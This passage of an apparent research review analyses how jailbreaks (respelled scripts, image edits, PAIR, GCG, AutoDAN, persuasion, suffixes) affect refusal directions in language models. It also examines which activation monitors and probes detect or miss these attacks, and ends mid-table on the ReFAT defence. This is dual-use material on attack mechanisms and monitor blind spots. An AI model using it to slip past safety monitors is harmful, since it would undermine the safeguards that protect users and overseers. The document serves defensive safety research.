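|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 17 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 29 | 72% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 38 | 45% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Leetspeak | 41 | 29% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Leetspeak | 46 | 0% | 0% |

The refusal direction found on Arabic accounts for many of the refusals of Arabizi requests, and for all of them in Gemma-2-9B. When these models recognise an Arabizi request as harmful, they seem to refuse it in the usual way, as would be expected if they miss the others because they don't recognise them. The other seven models refused too few Arabizi requests to test this.

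By contrast, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B refused nearly 90% of Leetspeak requests, but removing the English refusal direction ended few or none of those refusals. Bin Safi concludes that when a model reads a respelled script well, its refusal depends on something the single direction doesn't capture. Directions from one ordinary language generally did remove refusals in another, so a change of input alone is unlikely to explain the failure. If Bin Safi is right, a model with a low reading along the English direction might still refuse.

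The size of this effect is uncertain because the English results used for comparison vary widely. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction at layer 19 ended 93.5% of English refusals and 25.5% of Leetspeak ones when a program classified the answers by their wording. But when a language model classified the answers, removing it at layer 20 ended only 26% of English refusals, about the same as the 29% for Leetspeak in the table. In Llama, removing the direction ended only 22% to 30% of refusals in plain English.

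It is also unclear how well Llama-3.2-3B reads Leetspeak. It decoded requests poorly, and it refused far fewer of them after decoding than before. It may have been refusing partly because the text looked suspicious, and such refusals could depend on a different direction. Measuring how often it refuses harmless Leetspeak requests would help to test this.

### Replacing the harmful object in an image

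Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can also use an image to hide what a request is about. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues edited images to replace a harmful object with an ordinary one, leaving the surrounding scene unchanged. The written request didn't name the harmful object either, so the model had to infer it from the scene.

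Researchers computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B with the method of Arditi and colleagues. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the model's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, and kept the highest value. In the late layers, the similarity was highest for harmful text and moderate for images that still showed the harmful object. When the object was replaced, the similarity fell close to the lowest baseline. Because they kept the highest value, a strong signal at any of the three tokens would have shown up.

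Images alone don't explain the fall, since the unedited harmful prompts had images too. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to harmful text requests (*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*). Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.9% of them, compared with 97.1% without the image. This control matters in other models, because a blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 model settings tested.

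Azulay and colleagues say the replacement suppresses the refusal signal and effectively shuts down the refusal mechanism. But they also suggest that refusal depends on the model perceiving harmful content in the image, which is closer to a failure to recognise harm. The edit removes the most obvious evidence of harm, so the refusal mechanism might still work but have little to respond to.

The answers support this reading for many of the prompts. Across all attempts with replaced objects, Qwen3-VL-32B misunderstood the task 62.6% of the time, complied fully 31.0% of the time and refused 1.9% of the time. The published curve averages over prompts without separating these outcomes. If the plotted prompts had similar results, much of the low average comes from cases where the model misunderstood the request.

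The cases of full compliance are harder to explain, because the model must have inferred the harmful object at some point. The attack prompt has the model interpret the image before answering, so the model may infer the object only while writing its response, after the refusal signal has been measured at the end of the prompt. Measuring again just after the model names the object would show whether a refusal signal then appears.

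The harmful meaning may also emerge while the model processes the prompt, but in layers too late to trigger refusal. Using a method that converts intermediate activations into likely next words, Azulay and colleagues found that words for the dangerous object stayed prominent in the later layers even after the object was replaced in the image. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, report a similar delay for disguised words in Llama-3-8B, where the harmful meaning appears only after layer 12, the layer at which the refusal direction works best. However, the image result comes from the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which was naming an object in one word rather than answering a harmful request. Nobody has measured harm and refusal on the same image prompts, or tested what restoring the refusal signal would do.

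### When "suppression" is a safe label

A low refusal signal is stronger evidence of suppression when the attack leaves the request unchanged. An adversarial suffix does not change the activations at the request tokens, so if the refusal signal falls, suppression is a reasonable conclusion even without a separate measure of whether the model recognises the harm. Translation, respelling and image editing change the request, so they can prevent the model from recognising the harm. For these attacks, a study that measures only the refusal direction should report a low refusal signal and leave the cause open.

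Adding a harm probe helps only if the probe works on the disguised text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested this on two content guards, which are models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained probes on plain text and applied them to 19 kinds of encoded text. By an ordinary significance test, the probes seemed to detect harmful content in 17 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. Only four encodings per guard remained after controls for prompt length and for encodings that the underlying model can't decode. For genuine ciphers, they report recognition as "unmeasured", since the model may recognise harm that the probe misses.

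## Why measurements of the same attacks disagree

Two studies of the same attack can report opposite effects on the refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* found that, in models with no added defence, all six attacks it tested, including PAIR and GCG, lowered activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. But *HARC* found the direction active under PAIR, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found it active in the middle layers under several of the same attacks.

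The other four attacks in the Fail-Closed study were handwritten jailbreak templates, persuasive rewordings of the request, AutoDAN, and FlipAttack, which scrambles a request and has the model unscramble it. The researchers used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and measured the cosine between the model's activations and the refusal direction, averaged over the layers.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also describe a "marked decline" in this cosine at the last token under jailbreaks in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, to motivate a training method called DeepRefusal. They give no figures and don't name the model or the attacks, so their description supports the general pattern but doesn't help explain the exceptions.

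Two further studies are more useful for that. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared successful attacks with failed ones, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball and colleagues) compared 26 kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how the five studies' measurement methods differ.

| Study | Models | Layers | Token position | Quantity | Compared with | Only successful attacks? |
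|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Closed Alignment* | Not named in the text | Average over layers | Not stated | Cosine | Same requests without the attack | Not stated |
| *HARC* | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 27 of 32 | Post-instruction token for refusal, last instruction token for harm | Projection | Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts | Yes |
| *Robust Harmful Features* | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Middle layers | End of the instruction | Mean absolute activation of attention heads | Same requests, refused | Yes |
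| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B | One middle layer | Last instruction token | Cosine with a harmfulness direction | Harmful requests without the attack | Yes |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Several | Mainly template tokens | Strength of selected features | Openly harmful rewrites, refused | Successes and failures reported separately |

### Differences that could explain the conflict

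The two studies differ about the middle layers mostly in emphasis. Both describe a signal that an attack weakens, but one stresses what is left. Activity in those layers fell too, though by less than half, and 83% is only the largest drop that the Fail-Closed study found.

The conflict over PAIR is more serious, and the choice of layer could explain some of it. As an invented example, suppose a refused request has a cosine of 0.4 with the refusal direction at each of four layers, and a jailbreak lowers it to 0.1 at the first three but not the fourth. A study that averages the four layers would find a 56% drop, from 0.4 to 0.175, while a study that measures only the last layer would find none. This could plausibly happen under PAIR in Llama. The harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12, so a rewrite that makes a request look harmless may lower both there, even if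 the refusal signal is high by layer 27. Plotting the refusal signal at every layer under PAIR, on the same scale as for refused requests, would test this.

The extra text in a PAIR rewrite could also dilute the refusal signal, which would lower a cosine but not a projection.

Counting failed attacks is unlikely to explain the disagreement if the model refused those attempts. On the undefended models, success rates ranged from 0% for AutoDAN on Llama 3 8B to 89.5% for the same attack on Gemma 2 2B, so failures can make up most of an average over all attempts. Including refused attempts should keep the average refusal signal high, so leaving them out would make the drop larger and the conflict with *HARC* worse.

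However, a failed attack isn't always a refusal. PAIR can soften a request so much that the model answers it and the judge rates the answer harmless. For example, PAIR rewrote one request about smuggling as a request for a travel guide to an imaginary island. The refusal signal would then be low because there was little to refuse, but the attack would still count as a failure. PAIR failed on 68% to 89% of requests in the five undefended models, so these cases could lower the average substantially. Measuring refusals and harmless answers separately would show by how much.

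The size of a drop in cosine is also hard to interpret without the cosine for harmless requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports both for a version of Llama 3 8B retrained to refuse along several directions. The first five directions had cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. If a harmful request scores 0.075 and a harmless one 0.03, a 60% drop makes them equal, and a 40% drop leaves a third of the difference. If undefended models have similar cosines, an 83% drop would take a harmful request well below the harmless level.

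None of these readings shows that the drop causes the model to comply. The Fail-Closed study includes one restoration test, on a Gemma 2 9B model that had received extra refusal training but was still as vulnerable to FlipAttack as the original. The attack lowered activation along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82.0% of requests. Restoring the direction during the answer reduced success to 0%, compared with 80.0% for a random vector of the same length. This is strong evidence against routing around the direction in this case, but it doesn't establish suppression, because FlipAttack scrambles the request and the model may not have detected the harm.

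### Successful and failed rewrites compared

Yeo and colleagues measured something finer than a single direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to break an activation into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation z as

z ≈ b + Σ aᵢ vᵢ

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature. The autoencoder learns many more features than the activation has entries (8 times as many for Llama and 32 times for Gemma), but training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one token.

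For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction in each layer and ranked them all by their estimated effect on the start of the answer. They called the features that appeared in every category "refusal" features and the others "harm" features. Reversing and amplifying the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while doing the same to random features weakened them by 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore seem to feed into the refusal features.

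The attacks came from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests worded to look harmless. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each one as an openly harmful request and kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version. The table shows how much weaker the features were on the disguised version.

| Model | Refusal features, attack succeeded | Refusal features, attack failed | Harm features, attack succeeded | Harm features, attack failed |
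|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Failed attacks are a good comparison because they use the same kind of disguise. In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far in successful attacks as in failed ones. Llama's harm features barely changed, which is consistent with suppression. Gemma's fell by about half, so weaker recognition of harm may explain part of its compliance.

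The comparison covers only the openly harmful rewrites that the models refused, which were 38% and 42% of the total. The autoencoders also came from base models, although earlier work suggests that they transfer well to chat models.

The same study also tested suffixes, but GCG didn't work on either model, so the researchers used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused most of the drop, and reversing the harm features after that word had much less additional effect. The suffix may therefore interrupt the same path from harm to refusal.

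For Llama-3.1-8B, these results are almost the reverse of what *HARC* found under PAIR, where the harm reading was negative and the refusal direction was active. Both studies used requests reworded to look harmless. The harm readings may differ because Yeo and colleagues chose all their features for closeness to the refusal direction, so their harm features might not reflect a drop along the separate harmfulness direction.

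The refusal readings are harder to reconcile. They were taken at different depths and on different sets of attacks. Either difference could matter, but nobody has taken both measurements on the same PAIR prompts. He and colleagues found earlier that a refusal-promoting head stays fully active under PAIR in Llama-2-7B, which makes it less likely that the HARC result is a fluke of one layer. The active refusal signal under PAIR remains unexplained.

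### What different jailbreaks have in common

If all jailbreaks had the same internal effect, disagreements about any one of them would more likely come from the measurements. Ball and colleagues looked for such a shared effect using 352 harmful requests. For each kind of jailbreak that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector at the last instruction token of a middle layer, averaging over 282 requests:

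jailbreak vector = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

The vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in fairly similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. Some similarity could arise because a transformer's activations tend to cluster, so the researchers also computed a vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other.

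They then subtracted each jailbreak vector while the model answered prompts that had all succeeded without the subtraction, most of which used other kinds of jailbreak. To see how much of the effect came from harmfulness, they repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from each vector.

| Model | Success after subtracting the jailbreak vector | After subtracting it without its harmfulness component | After subtracting a random vector |
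|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Vectors from one attack blocked nearly all the others. Even the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped every attack tested in Qwen and both Vicuna models. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 percentage points, while the losses were at most 2.8 points in Vicuna and MPT and 5 points in the Llama models.

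Without the harmfulness component, the vectors blocked far fewer attacks in every model except MPT. Relative to the random vector, they kept about 30% of their blocking effect in Vicuna and Llama 2, about half in Qwen and nearly all of it in MPT. Ball and colleagues report a residual success rate of 35% for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the two rates and their standard deviations are identical to the second decimal, so one entry may be a copying error.

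Removing the harmfulness direction hardly reduced the cosine similarity between the vectors, despite the loss of blocking. Both findings can hold because a component that makes up little of a vector's length has little effect on cosine similarity but can still account for most of the vector's effect on refusal. The rest of each vector could include suppressed refusal, a push towards agreement, or features that jailbreak prompts share for other reasons.

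Jailbreaks that lowered harmfulness more didn't clearly succeed more often. Asking for the answer as a poem produced one of the largest drops but worked on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. One persona prompt lowered harmfulness much less in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time. Lower harmfulness may help many jailbreaks without determining which ones succeed.

Token position also matters. When a suffix follows the request, the last instruction token belongs to the suffix, so a drop in harmfulness measured there may reflect the suffix's final word rather than a loss of the harm signal at the request itself. Ball and colleagues partly guarded against this by computing a second harmfulness direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens. With this direction, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT, but the general pattern was the same.

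### When a model has several refusal directions

Two studies may also disagree because they measure different refusal directions in the same model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also required that removing the vector leave the model's answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

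They extended the search to whole regions of directions. Given n basis vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

lies in a *refusal cone* if it meets the same conditions. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative one could push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

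Directions at right angles can still affect one another. Ablating one in early layers lowered the activations' cosine with another in later layers, because the layers in between combine the two nonlinearly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly passed, although those found later in the search had weaker effects.

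When the researchers ablated one of these independent directions, the model answered some harmful requests even though the standard refusal direction was nearly as active as before. Researchers who measured only the standard direction would conclude that the model had routed around it, while those who measured the ablated direction would report suppression.

Two studies of the same jailbreak can also disagree if refusal involves a mixture of directions and they measure different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refused request scores 6 on direction A and 4 on direction B, which are at right angles, and that harmless requests score 0 on both. The difference of means then points along (6, 4). If a jailbreak lowers A to 1 and leaves B at 4, the projection on the difference of means falls 58%, from 7.2 to about 3.1, but a study that measures only B finds no change.

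Prompts alone can also suppress these additional directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes to elicit an agreeing answer and to suppress one independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced the cosine similarity with that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

Having several refusal directions doesn't seem to protect an undefended model much. In the Fail-Closed study, ablating the standard direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama 3 8B from 2.5% to 92.0%, so any remaining refusal signals were rarely enough to make the model refuse. Refusal may normally require several signals together, in which case an attack needs to weaken only one of them.

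The best evidence that real jailbreaks affect refusal directions unevenly comes from the retrained Llama 3 8B model. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered its first two directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%, while GCG lowered all five by only 10% to 15%. The retraining was meant to create backup directions, so an ordinary model may behave differently. Uneven suppression could explain why one study finds a smaller drop than another. It does not yet explain why *HARC* finds the refusal direction active, because PAIR lowered all five directions in the retrained model.

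## What a monitor that reads the direction can and cannot catch

Whether jailbreaks lower the refusal signal also determines whether a safeguard can rely on that signal. A monitor is a check that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when a request or an answer looks dangerous. One kind needs little extra compute because it reads activations that the model already computes. The simplest version would project the activations at the end of the prompt onto the refusal direction and raise an alarm if the result exceeded a threshold.

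Such a monitor helps only with harmful requests that the model answers, because refusals already deal with the others. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and the monitor flags a share h of those it answers, together they stop this share of all harmful requests:

p + (1 − p) × h

The size of h depends on how the jailbreaks work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless requests score 3 on the refusal direction, refused harmful ones score 8, and the alarm goes off at 6. If a jailbreak suppresses the score to 3, the same change that produces the harmful answer also keeps the alarm from going off, so h is close to zero. A lower threshold helps only if the suppression is partial. An alarm set at 4.5 would catch an attacked request that scores 5, but it would also flag any harmless request that scores 4.5 or more.

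If the jailbreak routes around the direction, the score stays near 8 and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor could also look for a strong refusal signal followed by a helpful answer. That combination is evidence of an attack but not proof, because a jailbreak wrapper can raise the readings of harmless requests too, as Bosco and Srinivasan found with their harm detector.

When the model doesn't detect the harm in a prompt, the refusal and harmfulness readings both stay low. The remaining options are to check the answer, where the harm may be plainer, or to run a separate classifier on the prompt, which may detect harm that the model didn't.

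| Mechanism | Refusal direction, end of prompt | Harmfulness direction, end of request | Check of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Silent, or weak if suppression is partial | Alarm | Alarm |
| Routing around | Alarm | Alarm, as a rule | Alarm |
| Non-recognition | Silent | Silent | Alarm, if the answer is plainly harmful |

### Does Latent Guard add anything to the model's refusals?

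The results in the table are a reason to monitor harmfulness instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* proposes such a monitor, Latent Guard. It uses the paper's harmfulness score, which shows whether an activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless average. It averages this score over all layers at the last instruction token and raises an alarm if the result is zero or more.

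Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. This is what we would expect if persuasion suppressed refusal and left the harm signal in place. But each monitor used its own threshold, so Latent Guard may have caught more of these prompts because it flags more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

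Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) removed this advantage in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 open models on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The harmful requests used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, and the harmless ones came in similar wrappers or contained violent-sounding words. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians over the models.

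| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard | 23% |
| Linear probe at the last instruction token, 2,000 training examples per class | 32% |
| Text classifier with no access to the model, same examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's formula at the last post-instruction token | 44% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model's own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch clearly more in any of them. On persuasion prompts, Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless requests better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models, the opposite of the original finding. The thresholds may explain part of the conflict, and the choice of models may also matter, since Qwen2 was not among the 15.

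The best result in the table comes from the position where refusal forms. To find out whether that reading tracks harm or refusal, Mishra and colleagues used requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let π(A) be the probability that A's score is higher on a request A refused than on one A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Then

coupling = π(A) + π(B) − 1

A score that depends only on the request has a coupling of zero, because whenever it matches A's refusals it must mismatch B's. At the last instruction token, the coupling was between 0.05 and 0.15 for every monitor. At the last post-instruction token it was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the model's probability of opening with a refusal. A plain projection onto a refusal direction also caught almost exactly as many requests as Latent Guard's formula at the last post-instruction token. The best activation monitor in the table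 therefore in effect detects whether the model will refuse.

The monitor can still catch more harmful requests than the model's refusals do, because its continuous score also registers requests that the model nearly refused. It flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. In the formula above, h is 0.18, so the monitor would add about 12 percentage points to the 32% of harmful requests that refusals stop. This probably overstates the benefit, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by matching phrases. When they had 135 supposed answers to harmful requests checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used unlisted phrases.

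The pattern held across all 38 activation monitors in the study. Those that outperformed the model's refusals all had a coupling of at least 0.25, and none with a coupling of 0.18 or less clearly did so. Partial suppression would produce this pattern, because a refusal monitor detects requests whose signal has fallen just below the level needed for a refusal but misses those whose signal has collapsed.

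The two token positions produced different errors on a harmless prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the last instruction token but not at the later token. Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the later token, matching the model's refusal.

The models typically refused only 4.7% of persuasive harmful requests. In the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined in detail, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive requests received an answer and passed both Latent Guard readings and Llama Guard 3. The probe with 2,000 training examples per class ranked persuasive requests better than a matching text classifier in every model, so some usable harm signal survives. But the probe caught no more harmful requests overall than the refusals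 did. It performed much better when its threshold was set only on harmless requests that sound alarming, but it then flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4% of them.

Mishra and colleagues read only two token positions, with fairly simple classifiers, so a harm signal spread over many tokens could have escaped them.

### High scores that depend on the test set

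The detector in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reads many parts of the model. It selects those whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, standardises the activations, and combines the strongest into one score, without any training. The study reports F1 scores averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.

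Over ten test sets, the detector scored 0.888 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, and 0.599 for Llama Guard 3. In Llama-2-7B it scored only 0.752, and on two sets of attack prompts it did slightly worse than the model's own refusals. The most striking gain was on SALAD-Bench, where Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. That baseline is unusually poor, since each set was half harmful and half harmless and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 0.33.

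These scores are good evidence that the model's activations contain more information than can be inferred from its refusals. They are weaker evidence for the study's account of jailbreaks, because the detector doesn't single out the heads that stay active under attack. Those heads also responded mainly to the attack text, so a similar detector could do well by recognising jailbreak wording. A better test uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, like those on which Latent Guard performed near chance.

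The harm probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* flagged every harmful request and no harmless ones when the model's reply was forced to open with agreement. This perfect score depends on the choice of attack. Forcing the opening leaves the prompt unchanged, so the score only measures how well the probe separates harmful from harmless requests in ordinary prompts. A refusal monitor at the end of the prompt would also be unaffected by this attack.

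The probe was much less reliable on new wording. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training examples, but 0.49 on unsafe requests from another test set. Kwon tried to fix this by training on several sources of harmful requests. The new probe was more sensitive, but the false alarm rate on safe requests that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 64%.

### Looking for an abnormal refusal signal

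A monitor doesn't have to treat a low refusal signal as safe. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, propose a monitor called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which raises an alarm when the pattern of refusal readings is unusual. It measures the cosine with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. Calling this list f, RTV computes its distance from the average list m for a group of ordinary prompts:

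distance = √[(f − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m)]

Here Σ describes how much the 15 numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a given difference adds more to the distance where readings are usually stable. RTV computes a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful prompts, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed. RTV can therefore catch a jailbreak that lowers the signal at some layers or tokens but not others, even if its average reading looks harmless.

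In Llama-3-8B, with 50 prompts per attack, RTV flagged 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. It also flagged every request written in Zulu or encoded in Base64. This qualifies the earlier table, since a model may process a disguised request in an unusual way even when it misses the harm. But harmless requests in Zulu may look just as unusual, and RTV's ordinary prompts were standard test requests, so these results don't show how often RTV would raise false alarms for people who write in Zulu.

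Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's misses on PAIR prompts to natural wording that resembles harmless prompts, which would fit suppression or non-recognition. But RTV would also miss a jailbreak that left the refusal signal the same as on refused prompts, because it would be close to the harmful group. Reporting whether the missed prompts were closer to the harmless or the harmful group would distinguish these cases and could help explain why studies disagree about PAIR.

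#### Finding the features that a jailbreak has silenced

Swain and Dutta address suppression more directly in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026). They use transcoders, networks that approximate a model's feed-forward parts with a large set of features, about 99% of which are inactive on any one prompt. A safety feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt pushes it towards activity, or because something does but other active features suppress it.

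To find features of the latter kind, Swain and Dutta multiply three quantities:

score = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

Drive measures how strongly prompts push the feature to activate, and suppression measures how strongly other features inhibit it. Each z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers switch the feature off. A high score should require all three to be high, but a feature with below-average drive and below-average suppression also gets a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

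In five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, switching off a single feature converted up to 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, the suppression acting on the highest-scoring features rose two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by as much as 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also increased compliance, so the suppression seems to be a cause of compliance.

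This method is suited to finding features rather than live monitoring, because measuring criticality requires repeated experiments and the score averages over many refused prompts. But drive and suppression can be measured on a single prompt, even when the feature is inactive. A monitor could in principle look for requests that strongly drive a known safety feature while other features suppress it. Its value would depend on how often harmless requests produce the same combination.

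### Do probes transfer between attacks?

A monitor trained on known jailbreaks may fail on new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods on five models. They trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for chance, since successes and failures were balanced.

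The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Ministral-8B was an exception, with consistently better transfer.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. This seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that a vector from one attack can block most others. But the attacks' success rates varied widely, with a median of 26% and a maximum over 90% in the Mistral model. A probe could therefore predict success partly by identifying the attack. Such a probe would work on familiar attacks and fail on a new one, even if they all suppressed refusal in the same way. The probes' poor transfer to new attacks is a serious problem for monitors, but only modest evidence that the mechanisms differ.

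The refusal direction and RTV avoid this problem because neither needs examples of jailbreaks, but both still miss attacks that leave the signal looking normal.

### Probes for Claude and Gemini

AI companies have also built activation probes for their own models, but not from the refusal direction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the system's linear probe on whole conversations labelled harmful or harmless. The probe reads Claude's activations as Claude writes its answer, and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm.

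The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probe would catch alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifiers pick up partly different signals.

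In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash over the whole prompt. The findings informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

Harmful content was particularly hard to detect in long prompts. For example, if ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each scored 8 for harm and the rest scored 0, the average would be only 0.08, but the maximum would still be 8. The researchers therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging, which improved detection in long prompts. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

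Both companies train their probes on labels for harm, so the probes may still detect harm when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. However, a probe could learn something that overlaps with the refusal direction, because harmful requests are usually the ones a model refuses. Anthropic's probe also reads the answer, which helps because *HARC* found that harm signals can return there after a model has missed the harm in the prompt. Attackers who optimise their prompts against a monitor can still weaken it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

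## Defences that train or restore the direction

Instead of monitoring the model, developers can retrain it to keep refusing when a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal, or add the signal back while the model runs. Most of these defences are designed on the assumption that jailbreaks suppress the signal. Their results therefore provide some evidence about how jailbreaks work, although a defence can stop an attack even if its designers are wrong about the mechanism.

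### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The approach goes back to Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They began with a restoration test on successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates. In three models, they reset each attacked prompt's component along the refusal direction to c, the average projection of the original harmful requests:

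x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + c r̂

Restoring the refusal signal to its ordinary level sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. Because the test raises the signal no further than that, the result is evidence against routing around, even for PAIR, but it can't show whether the attacks suppress the refusal direction or keep the model from recognising the request as harmful. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn, so it may lie closer to the harmfulness direction than most refusal directions do.

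Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates jailbreaks that suppress the refusal direction. It fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a random share of these requests, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations at every layer, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The training also includes harmless requests paired with helpful answers, with the activations left unchanged. Because training moves the refusal direction, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs without the direction being removed.

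The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a more general method that searches for the change to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to resist it.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
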